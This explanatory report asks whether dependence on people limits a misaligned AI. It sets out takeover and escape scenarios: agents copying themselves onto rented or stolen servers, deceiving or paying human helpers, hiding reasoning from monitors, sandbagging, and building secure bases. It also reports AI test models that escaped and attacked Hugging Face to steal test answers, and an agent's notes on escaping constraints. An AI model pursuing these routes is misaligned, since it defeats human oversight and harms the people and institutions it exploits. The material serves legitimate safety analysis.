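# Does a misaligned AI need human accomplices? Human dependence as a safety bottleneck

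## What an AI system gets from people

AI systems are computer programs that run on machines people build, house, power and pay for. People also choose what the systems learn, store the files that make them work, and decide which accounts and equipment to connect them to. Some researchers think an AI system could one day act against the wishes of everyone responsible for it. People might then be able to stop it by withholding what it needs, or its dependence might make no difference because the supplies would keep coming anyway. The outcome depends largely on what the system gets from people, which people provide it, and whether they could stop.

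A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be conscious or malicious. Misalignment can be trivial, but most of the worry concerns an extreme case that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls loss of control. In this case, one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

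### From training to use

A large language model is the kind of program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT. To build one, a developer's staff and contractors first gather text and images from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a standard form. In the next stage, called pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, known as *weights*, whenever it makes a mistake. For practical purposes, the file of numbers that holds the weights is the model, since anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it.

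Pre-training takes a lot of *compute*, meaning processing power, mostly from specialised chips called GPUs. Bengio and colleagues estimate that it requires tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that most developers rent this hardware from cloud companies, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market outside China.

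A pre-trained model has broad knowledge but isn't yet suited to a particular task. In post-training, people adapt it by writing examples of good answers, rating its attempts, and setting up rewards that push its weights towards the behaviour they want. The reward only approximates what the developer intends, which is one way a model can become misaligned. This stage needs a lot of human labour, though Bengio and colleagues note that developers increasingly use AI-generated training data instead. It can also be cheap for anyone who has a stronger model to imitate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one of its models this way for about $10,000, not counting pre-training.

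The developer must then store the weights and decide who gets them. Many companies keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download, and they cannot take back downloaded copies.

By itself, a model only produces output. To make an *agent*, developers connect it to tools such as a web browser, a memory database and a program that runs code, so that it can carry out long tasks on its own. Most useful tools require a *credential*, which is a password, key or account that lets its holder use a system or spend money. Somebody has to give a card number to an agent that books travel, or permission to change the code to an agent that repairs software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles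 for managing agents, among them least privilege (an agent should have only the access its task requires) and interruptibility (people should be able to stop it while it is running). Both assume that a person can give permission and withdraw it.

Every step an agent takes uses compute, and someone pays for it. A very active agent might produce five million tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, which Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, price at about $75. That is a small sum, but the model runs on expensive hardware. A cybersecurity director they interviewed said that a model near the frontier needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, and some designs need seventy-two or more. The agent's own machine can be an ordinary laptop if a company hosts the model and the agent uses it over the internet.

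All of this depends on physical upkeep. *There May Be Powerful AI Safety Levers in the Energy Sector*, a forum post, notes that a large data centre needs grids, substations, transformers and permits, and people manage all of these. Chips also wear out, and the research group AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at about five to seven years. Replacements come from a supply chain in which each step has only a few key firms and much of the know-how is engineers' unwritten knowledge.

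These supplies differ in how soon their loss would take effect. A server without electricity stops as soon as its backup power runs down. An agent that loses a credential immediately loses access to one system but keeps the rest. If the customer stops paying, the cloud company may keep providing the service until the bill falls due. If every chip factory closed, existing data centres could keep running for years. Training is already over by the time a model is in use, so refusing to supply data or ratings could affect the next version but not the copy running now.

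### Accomplices and suppliers

In this report, an *accomplice* is a person or organisation whose action a misaligned AI needs and gets. The term covers people in very different positions.

A *willing accomplice* helps knowingly. For example, an engineer at an AI company might discover that an agent is trying to get out of the company's network and help it by copying its weights to a private drive, because it has offered him money or because he thinks it ought to be free. An *unwitting accomplice* helps because of a deception. A help-desk worker might reset a password after a call from an agent imitating the finance director's voice. An *ordinary supplier* provides a service in the normal course of business, without being deceived or suspecting anything. A cloud company might rent a server to a customer whose payment clears, without asking what the server is for.

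The claim that a misaligned AI "needs humans" can mean at least three things. If it needs willing accomplices, it has to find people prepared to side with it, and everyone else's loyalty offers some protection. If unwitting accomplices will do, loyalty is not enough. The help-desk worker was loyal, but the company needed a rule about calling the finance director back. If the AI needs only ordinary suppliers, the claim is true but offers almost no reassurance. Power station staff keep every data centre on their grid running, whatever the programs inside are doing, without ever deciding to help a misaligned AI.

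An identity check can turn an ordinary supplier into an unwitting accomplice. Once a cloud company asks its customers who they are, an agent that could have bought a server without lying has to give a false answer, and a company that accepts the answer has been fooled. Banks call this kind of check "know your customer" (KYC). Someone whose password an agent steals is neither a supplier nor an accomplice, because they have done nothing for the agent and had no chance to refuse.

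### What makes a choke point

An AI system can depend on people who have no real power over it. A *choke point* is a dependence that people can use to stop the AI, and a dependence must pass four tests to count as one.

1. **No substitute.** The AI cannot get the same thing, or something that would do instead, from another source.
2. **Visible.** Someone in a position to act can tell that the AI is drawing on the supply.
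3. **Refusable.** That person has the power to cut the supply off, and can bear the cost of doing it.
4. **In time.** The cut takes effect before the AI has done serious harm or arranged a replacement.

Sastry and colleagues use a similar list to explain why governments might steer AI through compute. They argue that chips are detectable, excludable (people can be prevented from getting them), quantifiable, and made by a concentrated supply chain. Detectability corresponds to being visible, excludability to being refusable, and concentration affects whether substitutes exist. Their list does not include time, perhaps because they are mainly concerned with an industry whose training runs last for weeks or months, whereas a single agent can do a lot in an afternoon.

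### One agent, one server, one card

Suppose a shopkeeper rents one GPU server from a cloud company, pays for it with her own card, and runs an agent on it to handle customer complaints. Hers is the only copy of the weights, and the agent has no other accounts. She has told it to keep the number of open complaints low, and one morning it starts deleting complaints.

Here the server is a choke point, because the agent has nowhere else to run and no money to rent another machine. The shopkeeper can see the deletions in the log and switch the server off from her account page, though she will then have to answer her own email for a while. The agent stops within a minute or so, and the deleted complaints are still in a backup. Her card is a weaker choke point, since cancelling it might do nothing until the next bill.

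The arrangement is fragile, though, and it takes only one change to break it.

An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet has a substitute for the shopkeeper's card. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm (2025)* argues that, because people swap cryptocurrency so easily for goods and services, the ability to acquire it is almost the same as the ability to acquire resources. With enough in the wallet, the agent could rent a second server from any company that accepts cryptocurrency and copy itself there. The shopkeeper could still switch off the first machine, but this would no longer stop the agent. The agent would still need someone to rent it the second server, but an ordinary supplier could do that.

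Where an agent runs also affects who can see its dependence on people. Bollinger and colleagues compare four set-ups by who can observe them. When a company runs an agent in the cloud, the company and the model's provider both have detailed records, and outsiders see almost nothing. When an agent is built into a software product, the vendor can see all its activity, and the customer gets a filtered view of its own. When an agent works on a local machine but sends its reasoning to a hosted model, its actions appear in local records and its requests in the provider's, and outsiders could in principle observe the traffic between the two. An agent that runs wholly on local hardware, with an open-weight model, leaves almost no external traces. If the shopkeeper's agent ran on a forgotten computer in the back office, only she could see its dependence, and only if she looked. An engineer in the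 same set of interviews described models that run on consumer machines costing under $5,000 as having "extremely limited" reasoning, so in mid-2026 the best-hidden agents were also among the weaker ones. I would not rely on this for long, given how quickly small models improve.

Refusal can fail for technical or practical reasons. The developer of a hosted model can monitor its use, limit it, revoke a customer's access or withdraw the model entirely, but, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) (2026)* points out, loses these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded. If the shopkeeper's model were open-weight, she could still turn off her own server, but a developer who discovered a dangerous fault in the model could not do it for her. Bollinger and colleagues illustrate the practical problem with a detailed scenario in which a defence ministry's supply chain has run through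 an AI agent for six months. The officials have every legal right to switch the agent off, but the ministry's procedures now depend on its output, and overriding it disrupts operations. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the more general point that people can gradually lose meaningful control through delegation and institutional dependence, without any acute disaster. They add that delegation alone does not have this result, provided that people keep real decision rights and something to replace the system with.

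Finally, the agent's dependence on the shopkeeper's server is little protection if the agent acts faster than she can respond. Human intruders usually take weeks or months over a campaign, but Bollinger and colleagues think that an AI agent could acquire the resources it needs in hours. If she checks the log on Mondays and the agent finds a way out on Friday night, she finds out too late, even though the agent had no substitute for her server and she could have seen what it was doing and cut it off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities (2025)* treats a rogue AI confined to a few easily located data centres as the optimistic case, and judges shutdown much harder once the system has spread across personal computers. Its proposals therefore include measures to slow the spread beforehand: identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance-work sites,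 and public campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems.

### Where the views part

Nobody in this debate doubts that today's AI systems depend on people. The disagreement is over how much protection that gives.

Some regard AI's dependence on people as a real safeguard. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone would wreck the power and chip supply it runs on. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer says that to exterminate humanity, an AI would need, among other things, to persuade people to help it and later to manage without them. Others, including Holden Karnofsky in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* and the essay *It’s Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, think that a capable enough AI could get this help through theft, payment or deception. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from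 AI* describes a bleaker possibility in which AI doesn't need to trick anyone, because competition pushes companies and governments to hand over control and those that hold back lose out to their rivals.

Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether an AI can get compute and money that nobody knowingly provides, and how readily people help an agent that asks, pays or lies. People also disagree about whether an AI's goals and the training of its successors still depend on humans, how many people it takes to keep the chips and power running, and whether an AI with enough robots and industry could do without them entirely. The rest is partly political. Governments and companies could create choke points where none exist now by controlling chips, cloud computing and access, but they would have to set up these controls before anyone needed them, and somebody would have to be willing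 to use them.

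## The case that dependence on people is a real safeguard

The argument that AI's dependence protects people has four steps.

1. An AI system needs a continuing supply of electricity, working chips, money and access.
2. People provide that supply.
3. People can stop providing it.
4. A harmful AI therefore has to win people's cooperation, or at least keep it, for as long as it wants to go on operating.

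Dependence on people is an appealing safeguard largely because it doesn't rely on the AI's character. Nobody has a reliable way to tell what a model would do with more power, but it is easy to check that a data centre needs a power station. If the argument is right, people have some protection even from an AI whose developers got its goals wrong.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, because withholding a supply stops the AI only if that supply is a choke point. The fourth step doesn't specify what kind of cooperation the AI needs, and an ordinary supplier's cooperation is easy to keep. Several versions of the argument fill these gaps in different ways.

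### An AI that killed everyone would lose its power supply

The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, has described a conflict in which "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts replies that the AI could lose such a conflict too, because nobody would be left to run the power grid or make spare parts. An AI with long-term aims would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until it could do without them.

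AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to run power stations and chip factories by itself, but argues that it couldn't be sure without trying. Most people are dexterous enough for any job in a chip factory, but they would still need to learn the particular skills. An AI that killed everyone before practising would be relying on untested abilities to survive. If it practised first, people would have a good chance of noticing, because it is much easier to see that an AI is making semiconductors than that it is lying about its goals. It could instead force or persuade the existing workers to carry on, but they are spread across the world, and AI Impacts thinks that controlling all of them would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group.

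The post also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). One reader objected that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would presumably have secured its independence already. Another thought that an AI with enough automated industry might have years to learn how to repair and extend it. This second objection seems right. Chips last for years, and the remaining fuel would last much longer once homes and factories stopped using power. The AI would need to be confident that it could eventually build a chip factory, but it wouldn't need one ready on the first day. But a lot depends on how much human work the grid and the data centres need in the meantime, which the journalist Timothy B. Lee has tried to estimate.

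Self-preservation could also give an AI a reason to attack. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that the second might threaten the first. An AI that wanted to survive would have to weigh this danger against the danger of running out of spare parts, which is the only one AI Impacts considers.

The argument deters only an AI that values its own survival and judges its situation correctly. AI Impacts concedes that an AI without long-term goals might not care about dooming itself, though it adds that such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources. Bad judgement seems the bigger worry. One of the LessWrong readers imagined a fairly weak system that plays the part of a villain and takes over enough computing, communications and power to cause a disaster. When it later calls for maintenance, nobody is there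 to answer. The AI would have defeated itself as AI Impacts describes, but too late to prevent the disaster.

The argument is also mainly about extinction. *The AI apocalypse myth*, a popular version of it, calls the relationship between AI and people symbiotic and concludes that only a suicidal AI would wipe people out. One reader accepted this as a valid argument against near-total extinction in the short to medium term. Others replied that humans might survive as slaves or livestock, and that Uber's dependence on its drivers did not stop it from trying to develop driverless cars. An AI could also cause lesser harms, such as emptying bank accounts or blackmailing a government, without risking its electricity supply.

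This version would support a policy only with evidence that progress towards self-sufficiency is slow and easy to see. Governments would then have a good reason to watch for power stations and chip factories that can run without staff, and to stop any one AI system from operating a whole supply chain. They would still need to guard against cyberattacks as closely as before, because an AI can carry those out without a factory of its own.

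### Every copy costs money to run

Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, so a computer virus can spread to a million machines. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), the AI policy writer Dean Ball observes that every copy of a large language model, by contrast, is expensive to run. He considers this expense the only thing intrinsic to AI that prevents agents from copying themselves without limit. He thinks most other constraints on their spread will have to come from mechanisms that people devise and institutions enforce.

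At Bollinger and colleagues' price of about $75 a day per agent, a thousand very active agents would cost roughly $27 million a year, and a million would cost $27 billion. But this limits only agents that earn less than they cost to run. Ball expects some agents to do freelance work online and compete with each other until the pay barely covers their running costs. An extra copy would then lose money, and growth would stop unless the agents found something more profitable, which he suspects would be crime for many of them.

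Ball's argument therefore only partly supports those who find dependence reassuring. He thinks some agents will inevitably pay their own bills and have no owner, and he uses their need for money to show where institutions could constrain them. He proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier, usually tied to a responsible person. Institutions could then freeze the assets of an ownerless agent that committed crimes and exclude it from the legitimate economy. He opposes a complete ban on ownerless agents because it would push the law-abiding ones into crime too.

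An incident in July 2026 exposed a gap in the running-cost argument. Models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and carried out. The agents didn't have to cover their running costs, because OpenAI was paying. They still depended completely on OpenAI, since their weights never left its machines, and Ball notes that somebody could eventually have found those machines and shut them down. But according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column by the journalist Casey Newton, the agents began their escape on 9 July and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI failed to notice for several days.

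An AI agent's running costs would help identity checks and payment controls work if the bill usually reached someone who could tell what the computing was for. An agent that rents its own server leaves a customer record, but when an agent runs on its developer's account, the customer on record is the developer.

### People decide how much power an AI gets

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society and remained under human control. Their central distinction is between capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. But a capable system cannot escape control until it also acquires power, which they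 think people can prevent. Researchers who expect superintelligence tend to doubt this, so they concentrate on giving powerful AI the right goals.

Part of the case is that organisations adopt AI slowly when mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to check. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody would know in advance in real use.

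Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI systems have to earn access to important decisions. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something that mattered. Regulators can enforce the same discipline on companies. They revoked the licence of Cruise, a self-driving car company with worse safety results than its rival Waymo, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. Such a licence is close to an ideal choke point, since a company cannot get a substitute and the regulator can withdraw it after a visible accident.

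To control AI, Narayanan and Kapoor favor monitoring, automatic cut-offs, least privilege, and systems designed so that people can undo what an AI has done. They don't propose that a person approve every action, because they expect that kind of review to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to less careful competitors. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. But they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

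The original essay leaves out military AI, where adoption might follow different rules. Granting AI access step by step is also a safeguard only if good behaviour at one step predicts good behaviour at the next, and a deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to act otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem and point out that developers already test for deception and can examine a model's internals. That may be true, but their argument then depends more on those tests than their emphasis on external limits suggests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* questions whether slow adoption implies lasting control, since AI's effects could be gradual at first and then speed up.

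The Hugging Face attack is hard to fit into this picture, because the models took access they hadn't earned to the company's servers, before anyone had deployed them for any consequential purpose. Still, Venkatesh Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes a dispute over what happened, in which security sceptics saw an ordinary failure involving badly isolated software, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. If the sceptics are right, people did give the agents much of their power, through carelessness, and standard precautions would have withheld it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company afterwards replaced the affected credentials, tightened the rules for what could run on its computing clusters, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend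 measures of this sort, and none of them required a scientific breakthrough, but the company adopted them only after an attack.

In their newsletter in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before doing harm. They had human attackers in mind, but the point also applies to an AI agent acting on its own. They also argued that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, and that restricting powerful AI to a few hands is brittle because it relies on a single choke point. They would rather spread defences across society, an approach they call resilience. Someone who accepts their argument has a reason to improve security at banks, hospitals and software companies, and some reason to doubt that chip controls will do much.

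Slow deployment protects people only if organisations keep refusing access to unproven systems even when their competitors grant it. The essay's best evidence comes from medicine and transport, where regulation is strict and accidents are easy to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where researchers still argue about which harms the recommendation algorithms caused and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. An agent that handles a company's purchasing could easily be more like social media, with errors that surface months later and are hard to trace.

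### Somebody has to ask for the harm

The last version of the argument is that AI depends on people for instructions. In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. He said they needed context and a lot of prompting, and that people had to check the results and repeat the process. Fortune (2025) noted that he had borrowed the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's description of AI as "middle-to-middle", which roughly means that people still handle the beginning and end of a task. Sacks was writing mostly about jobs and competition, but the idea also applies to safety. If AI does only what people ask, it does serious harm only when somebody wants it to, and societies already have police and courts to deal with such people. After the attack on Hugging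 Face, a social media user told Newton, "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action."

However, an innocent instruction can lead to unintended harm. OpenAI's models broke into another company while taking a test, though nobody had asked them to. Newton thinks they did this because developers train models to achieve objectives, and the models are going to greater and greater lengths to achieve them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention similar behavior in a much simpler program, which learned to play a boat-racing game by circling the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. A person set the objective in both cases, but there was no harmful request for anyone to refuse. Some goals may also come from training, before any user gives an instruction.

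People are also playing a smaller part in instructing agents. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found the announcement misleading because the prompt was thousands of lines long and Google had not made clear how often people had to step in. But they accepted it as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account of constant prompting and checking. Reuters, which Newton quotes, reported that one agent at OpenAI had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. Reuters could not establish whether this was connected to the attack. If a later agent acted on such notes, its immediate instructions would have come from another agent.

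Even when someone intends harm, their request may not reveal it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who uses AI to trick a company's employee. The criminal might ask a model to summarise the employee's public posts and then to write a persuasive email, but a marketing department could make the same requests. A model that receives only one request at a time lacks the information to distinguish the criminal from the marketing department.

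If serious harm nearly always began with a person who wanted it, this version would support a policy of focusing on users by screening their requests and prosecuting misuse. One incident cannot show how often harm begins that way, and screening would still stop some criminals. But screening would not have protected Hugging Face, because the request came from the models' own developer, which only wanted to know how well the models would do on a test.

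## The case that help can be stolen, bought or obtained by deception

Those who doubt that dependence protects people agree that an AI needs electricity, chips, money and access, but they argue that it doesn't need anyone's informed consent to get them. A cloud company seldom knows what its customers are computing, and theft doesn't require the owner's consent. If the doubters are right, a misaligned AI could rely mostly on ordinary suppliers, with a few unwitting accomplices and perhaps no one who knows what they are helping.

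### One pair of hands

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In his scenario, an AI with no body works out how to design proteins that assemble themselves into microscopic machines. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that fill such orders, and finds someone online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the contents of the vials they ship (a passage quoted in the forum post *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*). The machines build better machines, and the AI no longer needs people.

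The laboratories in this story are ordinary suppliers filling an order. The person with the vials could also think the job is ordinary, if it pays well and the cover story is unremarkable. A blackmail victim would know something was wrong and could go to the police, but would probably assume the blackmailer was human.

Yudkowsky used nearly the same scenario in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). He argues more broadly there that a sufficiently capable AI with a reasonable connection to the world would soon manage without human infrastructure. If so, AI Impacts' argument about the power grid fails, because the AI would never have to run our power stations or chip factories. Yudkowsky says critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he hears this less since the program AlphaFold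 2 came out. But predicting a protein's shape falls far short of designing a self-copying factory made of proteins, which the scenario requires.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the scenario and thought a single compliant helper would probably be enough. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that Bostrom thought important for an AI seeking control. Three of them are ways to get help from people who don't understand what they are helping. The AI could manipulate people, hack into computers to steal hardware and money, or do work valuable enough to pay for whatever else it needed. It would do much of this while preparing in secret and pretending to be harmless.

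Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so it is unsurprising that the AI wins. The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether so much intelligence would bring matching power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size made humans dominant, but Davis replied that a much larger increase, before humans appeared, had no such effect.

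Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a longer story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes its main plot points. A company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable. Galvanic's tricks for catching an AI that is thinking about escape worked on earlier models, but Sable's thoughts drift into something like a new language, and the alarm doesn't go off. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention. When Galvanic makes a smaller version of the model, copies of Sable break into the company's systems and replace the new weights with ones they prefer. Throughout the story, Galvanic is an unwitting accomplice that supplies the computing power, the training and the successor model.

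The book's Sable has some abilities that current models lack. When AI in Context adapted the story for a video, it had Sable reason in words and run as many separate copies, to show that the plot doesn't depend on major design breakthroughs.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that tightening the world's defences in advance would stop a rogue superintelligence, as they explain on their book's website in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*. They suspect that some laboratory somewhere would make suspicious DNA for a high enough price. If not, the AI could buy robots and build its own laboratory, start a religion, or, most likely, use some channel that nobody has thought of. They conclude that the realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

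The argument that a far more intelligent AI would find a route we cannot foresee is hard to refute, and that is part of the problem with it. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* complains that writers on AI risk often assert that AI would win without giving much detail. If an unforeseeable route is always available, no evidence about laboratories, banks or cloud companies could count against the argument. Such evidence matters much more for an AI that is only about as clever as a person.

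### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

Holden Karnofsky makes this case in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*. He asks what would happen if AI systems worked together to overthrow humanity, leaving aside whether they would want to. In his scenario, each system can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do, and need not be any smarter than that person.

The argument starts with the number of AI copies that could be run. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will be able to run a great many copies. Karnofsky adapts rough figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which training the model takes 10^30 calculations and running it takes 10^14 per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to some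 300 million copies running for a year each. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The copies could then earn money as engineers, scientists or traders and use it to buy more hardware. They could also research ways to run more copies on the hardware they already had. Karnofsky thinks the population of copies could quickly reach billions.

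Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a busy agent costs $75 a day, so 300 million agents would cost about $8 trillion a year. The comparison is loose, because that is a 2026 price for 2026 models and Karnofsky was imagining a developer with its own hardware in about 2036. But it suggests that the copies would have to earn a lot, or that people would have to pay for them deliberately. Other people might not tolerate very large earnings. When Bostrom's reading group discussed an AI that traded its way to a large share of the world's wealth, one member predicted that the world would close the stock markets, or make buyers turn up in person and sign on paper, before it let that happen.

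People could still unplug the servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers, do research and eventually build military equipment without anyone shutting them down. He suggests several ways to get one:

- **Recruiting people.** The AIs could manipulate, deceive or threaten people, or sincerely promise to treat their helpers well once they were in charge. The helpers would receive inventions or instructions for making money, and would rent the servers and property in their own names.
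- **Staying put.** They could exploit security holes at the company that runs them, so that the staff saw AIs hard at work for the company while the same machines served the AIs' own plans.
- **Using weapons they already operate.** If armies had put AI in charge of enough drones, the AIs might be able to defend some territory, or to strike a deal with a government.

Karnofsky's AIs would sometimes rely on informed consent, because people who accept a sincere promise are willing accomplices. But the AIs would need only a few such people and could choose whom to ask, so most people's refusal would offer little protection. For some purposes, the AIs would not need to recruit anyone. Karnofsky notes that an AI could pose as a customer to rent server time, since nobody has to appear in person.

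Because the headquarters would officially belong to people, the authorities might find it hard to detect or act against. Even after they grew suspicious, it might, like many small countries, have enough weapons to inflict serious losses on an attacker, and the full scale of the threat might still be unclear.

Karnofsky doesn't think running fewer AIs would be enough to avoid the problem. That would leave spare computing power everywhere, and a single AI could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few helpers and start earning money. To outsiders, this might look like people renting servers for quantitative finance.

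Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The comparison is useful, though it leaves out the fact that AIs run on computers that people own. His argument relies on coordination among the AIs instead of superintelligence. He assumes from the start that they never inform on each other, which makes three hundred million of them far more dangerous than the same number who might. If some might inform, an AI planning a headquarters would have to guard against being reported by other AIs as well as by people.

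### Could anyone stop it renting a server?

In the forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) asked why so few people worried about AI systems that copy themselves to new machines, earn the money they need to run and adapt when people try to remove them. Such an agent, which is close to Karnofsky's single escaped AI, would open a cloud account, pay for a machine, install its weights and start the copy. If a GPU costs a dollar an hour, the agent must keep earning at least that much. Segerie thought that an agent that could also hide would be practically impossible to eradicate, because one copy on a private computer could start the spread again.

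The main objection in the comments was that these agents would be stuck at the fringes of society. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models, with far less computing power, while evading the police. The commenter thought a superintelligence could do that but doubted that a model of roughly human ability could. The commenter was more worried about the millions of possibly misaligned models that companies would meanwhile be using for sensitive work.

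The same person thought crime would be hard to stop but payments for computing power would be relatively easy to block. If so, a group of agents could steal a lot of money and be unable to spend it on computing power.

Others thought the supply would be difficult to lock down, because that would mean controlling who buys and rents ordinary servers with eight GPUs. One participant had rented three the week before without an identity check. Another pointed to the many untracked GPUs in gaming computers and data centres around the world. Agents could recruit people to buy GPUs in shops or set up sham start-ups, and could house the machines with operators who asked few questions. If the United States and its allies cracked down, the agents could turn to a country with laxer rules. The biggest models would not fit on one eight-GPU server, but one participant roughly calculated that splitting a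 very large model across twenty of them would probably work over an ordinary data-centre connection.

The person who made this case in most detail argued only that rogue agents of about human ability might be difficult to shut down completely. They did not claim that such agents could get even 5% of the world's GPUs, and they expected the agents' position to worsen as people handled newer chips more carefully. This argument is compatible with much of the objection, which was mainly about whether such agents would ever matter.

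Rogue AIs might matter if governments decided to slow AI development down. Ordinary AI projects need human employees, which makes them easier to trace and shut down, and they can hire only so many good researchers. A project run by rogue AIs would have neither limitation. The objector expected that governments able to coordinate a slowdown could also severely restrict the rogue AIs. Another commenter agreed that this would reduce the risk, but guessed that powerful rogue AIs might still make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Restrictions could plausibly limit the AIs' growth, but a slowdown might last for years, and even a small group of them could use the time to catch up.

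### Traces, rivals and mistakes

An AI that steals or buys help leaves evidence with its victims and sellers, and this evidence accumulates as the operation grows. The objector in the forum argument likewise said that the more labour the agents have, the easier they are to detect and shut down.

One reply was that the agents could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, so that the discovery of one would not lead to the rest. Insurgents and hacker networks have proved very hard to eliminate, even for opponents with large budgets. This argument is convincing for a small operation, but less so for one that intends to defeat the world's armies. Cells that share little are also hard to coordinate, and Karnofsky's AIs eventually need factories. They would be most at risk partway through, when they were too big to pass for a trading firm but still too weak to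 defend themselves.

These agents would also compete with human criminals, who already look for badly guarded servers and stolen passwords, and who have contacts and experience that a new agent lacks. Honest work might not pay either. One of Segerie's readers argued, much as Dean Ball did, that competition would cut agents' pay to the cost of their computing, though in the reader's version the rivals belong to companies. An agent using stolen computing power would avoid this problem because it wouldn't pay for the computing.

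Defenders would have AI too. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI systems doesn't help if the systems side with each other against people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AI could find and fix many superficial security flaws, but think any AI able to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would itself be dangerous. Neither reply covers a lone AI agent with human-level ability facing a bank that runs a thousand well-behaved copies of the same model. The bank should usually win if it has set those copies to work on its security.

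A plan with many steps can fail at any of them, and one helper who talks could expose it. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* suggests that an AI might avoid these risks by being patient, since it doesn't age and could act covertly for longer than people usually plan ahead. But developers keep replacing their models, so a waiting AI would have to make sure that it, or a successor with the same goals, was still running when the opportunity came. Another AI might also act first.

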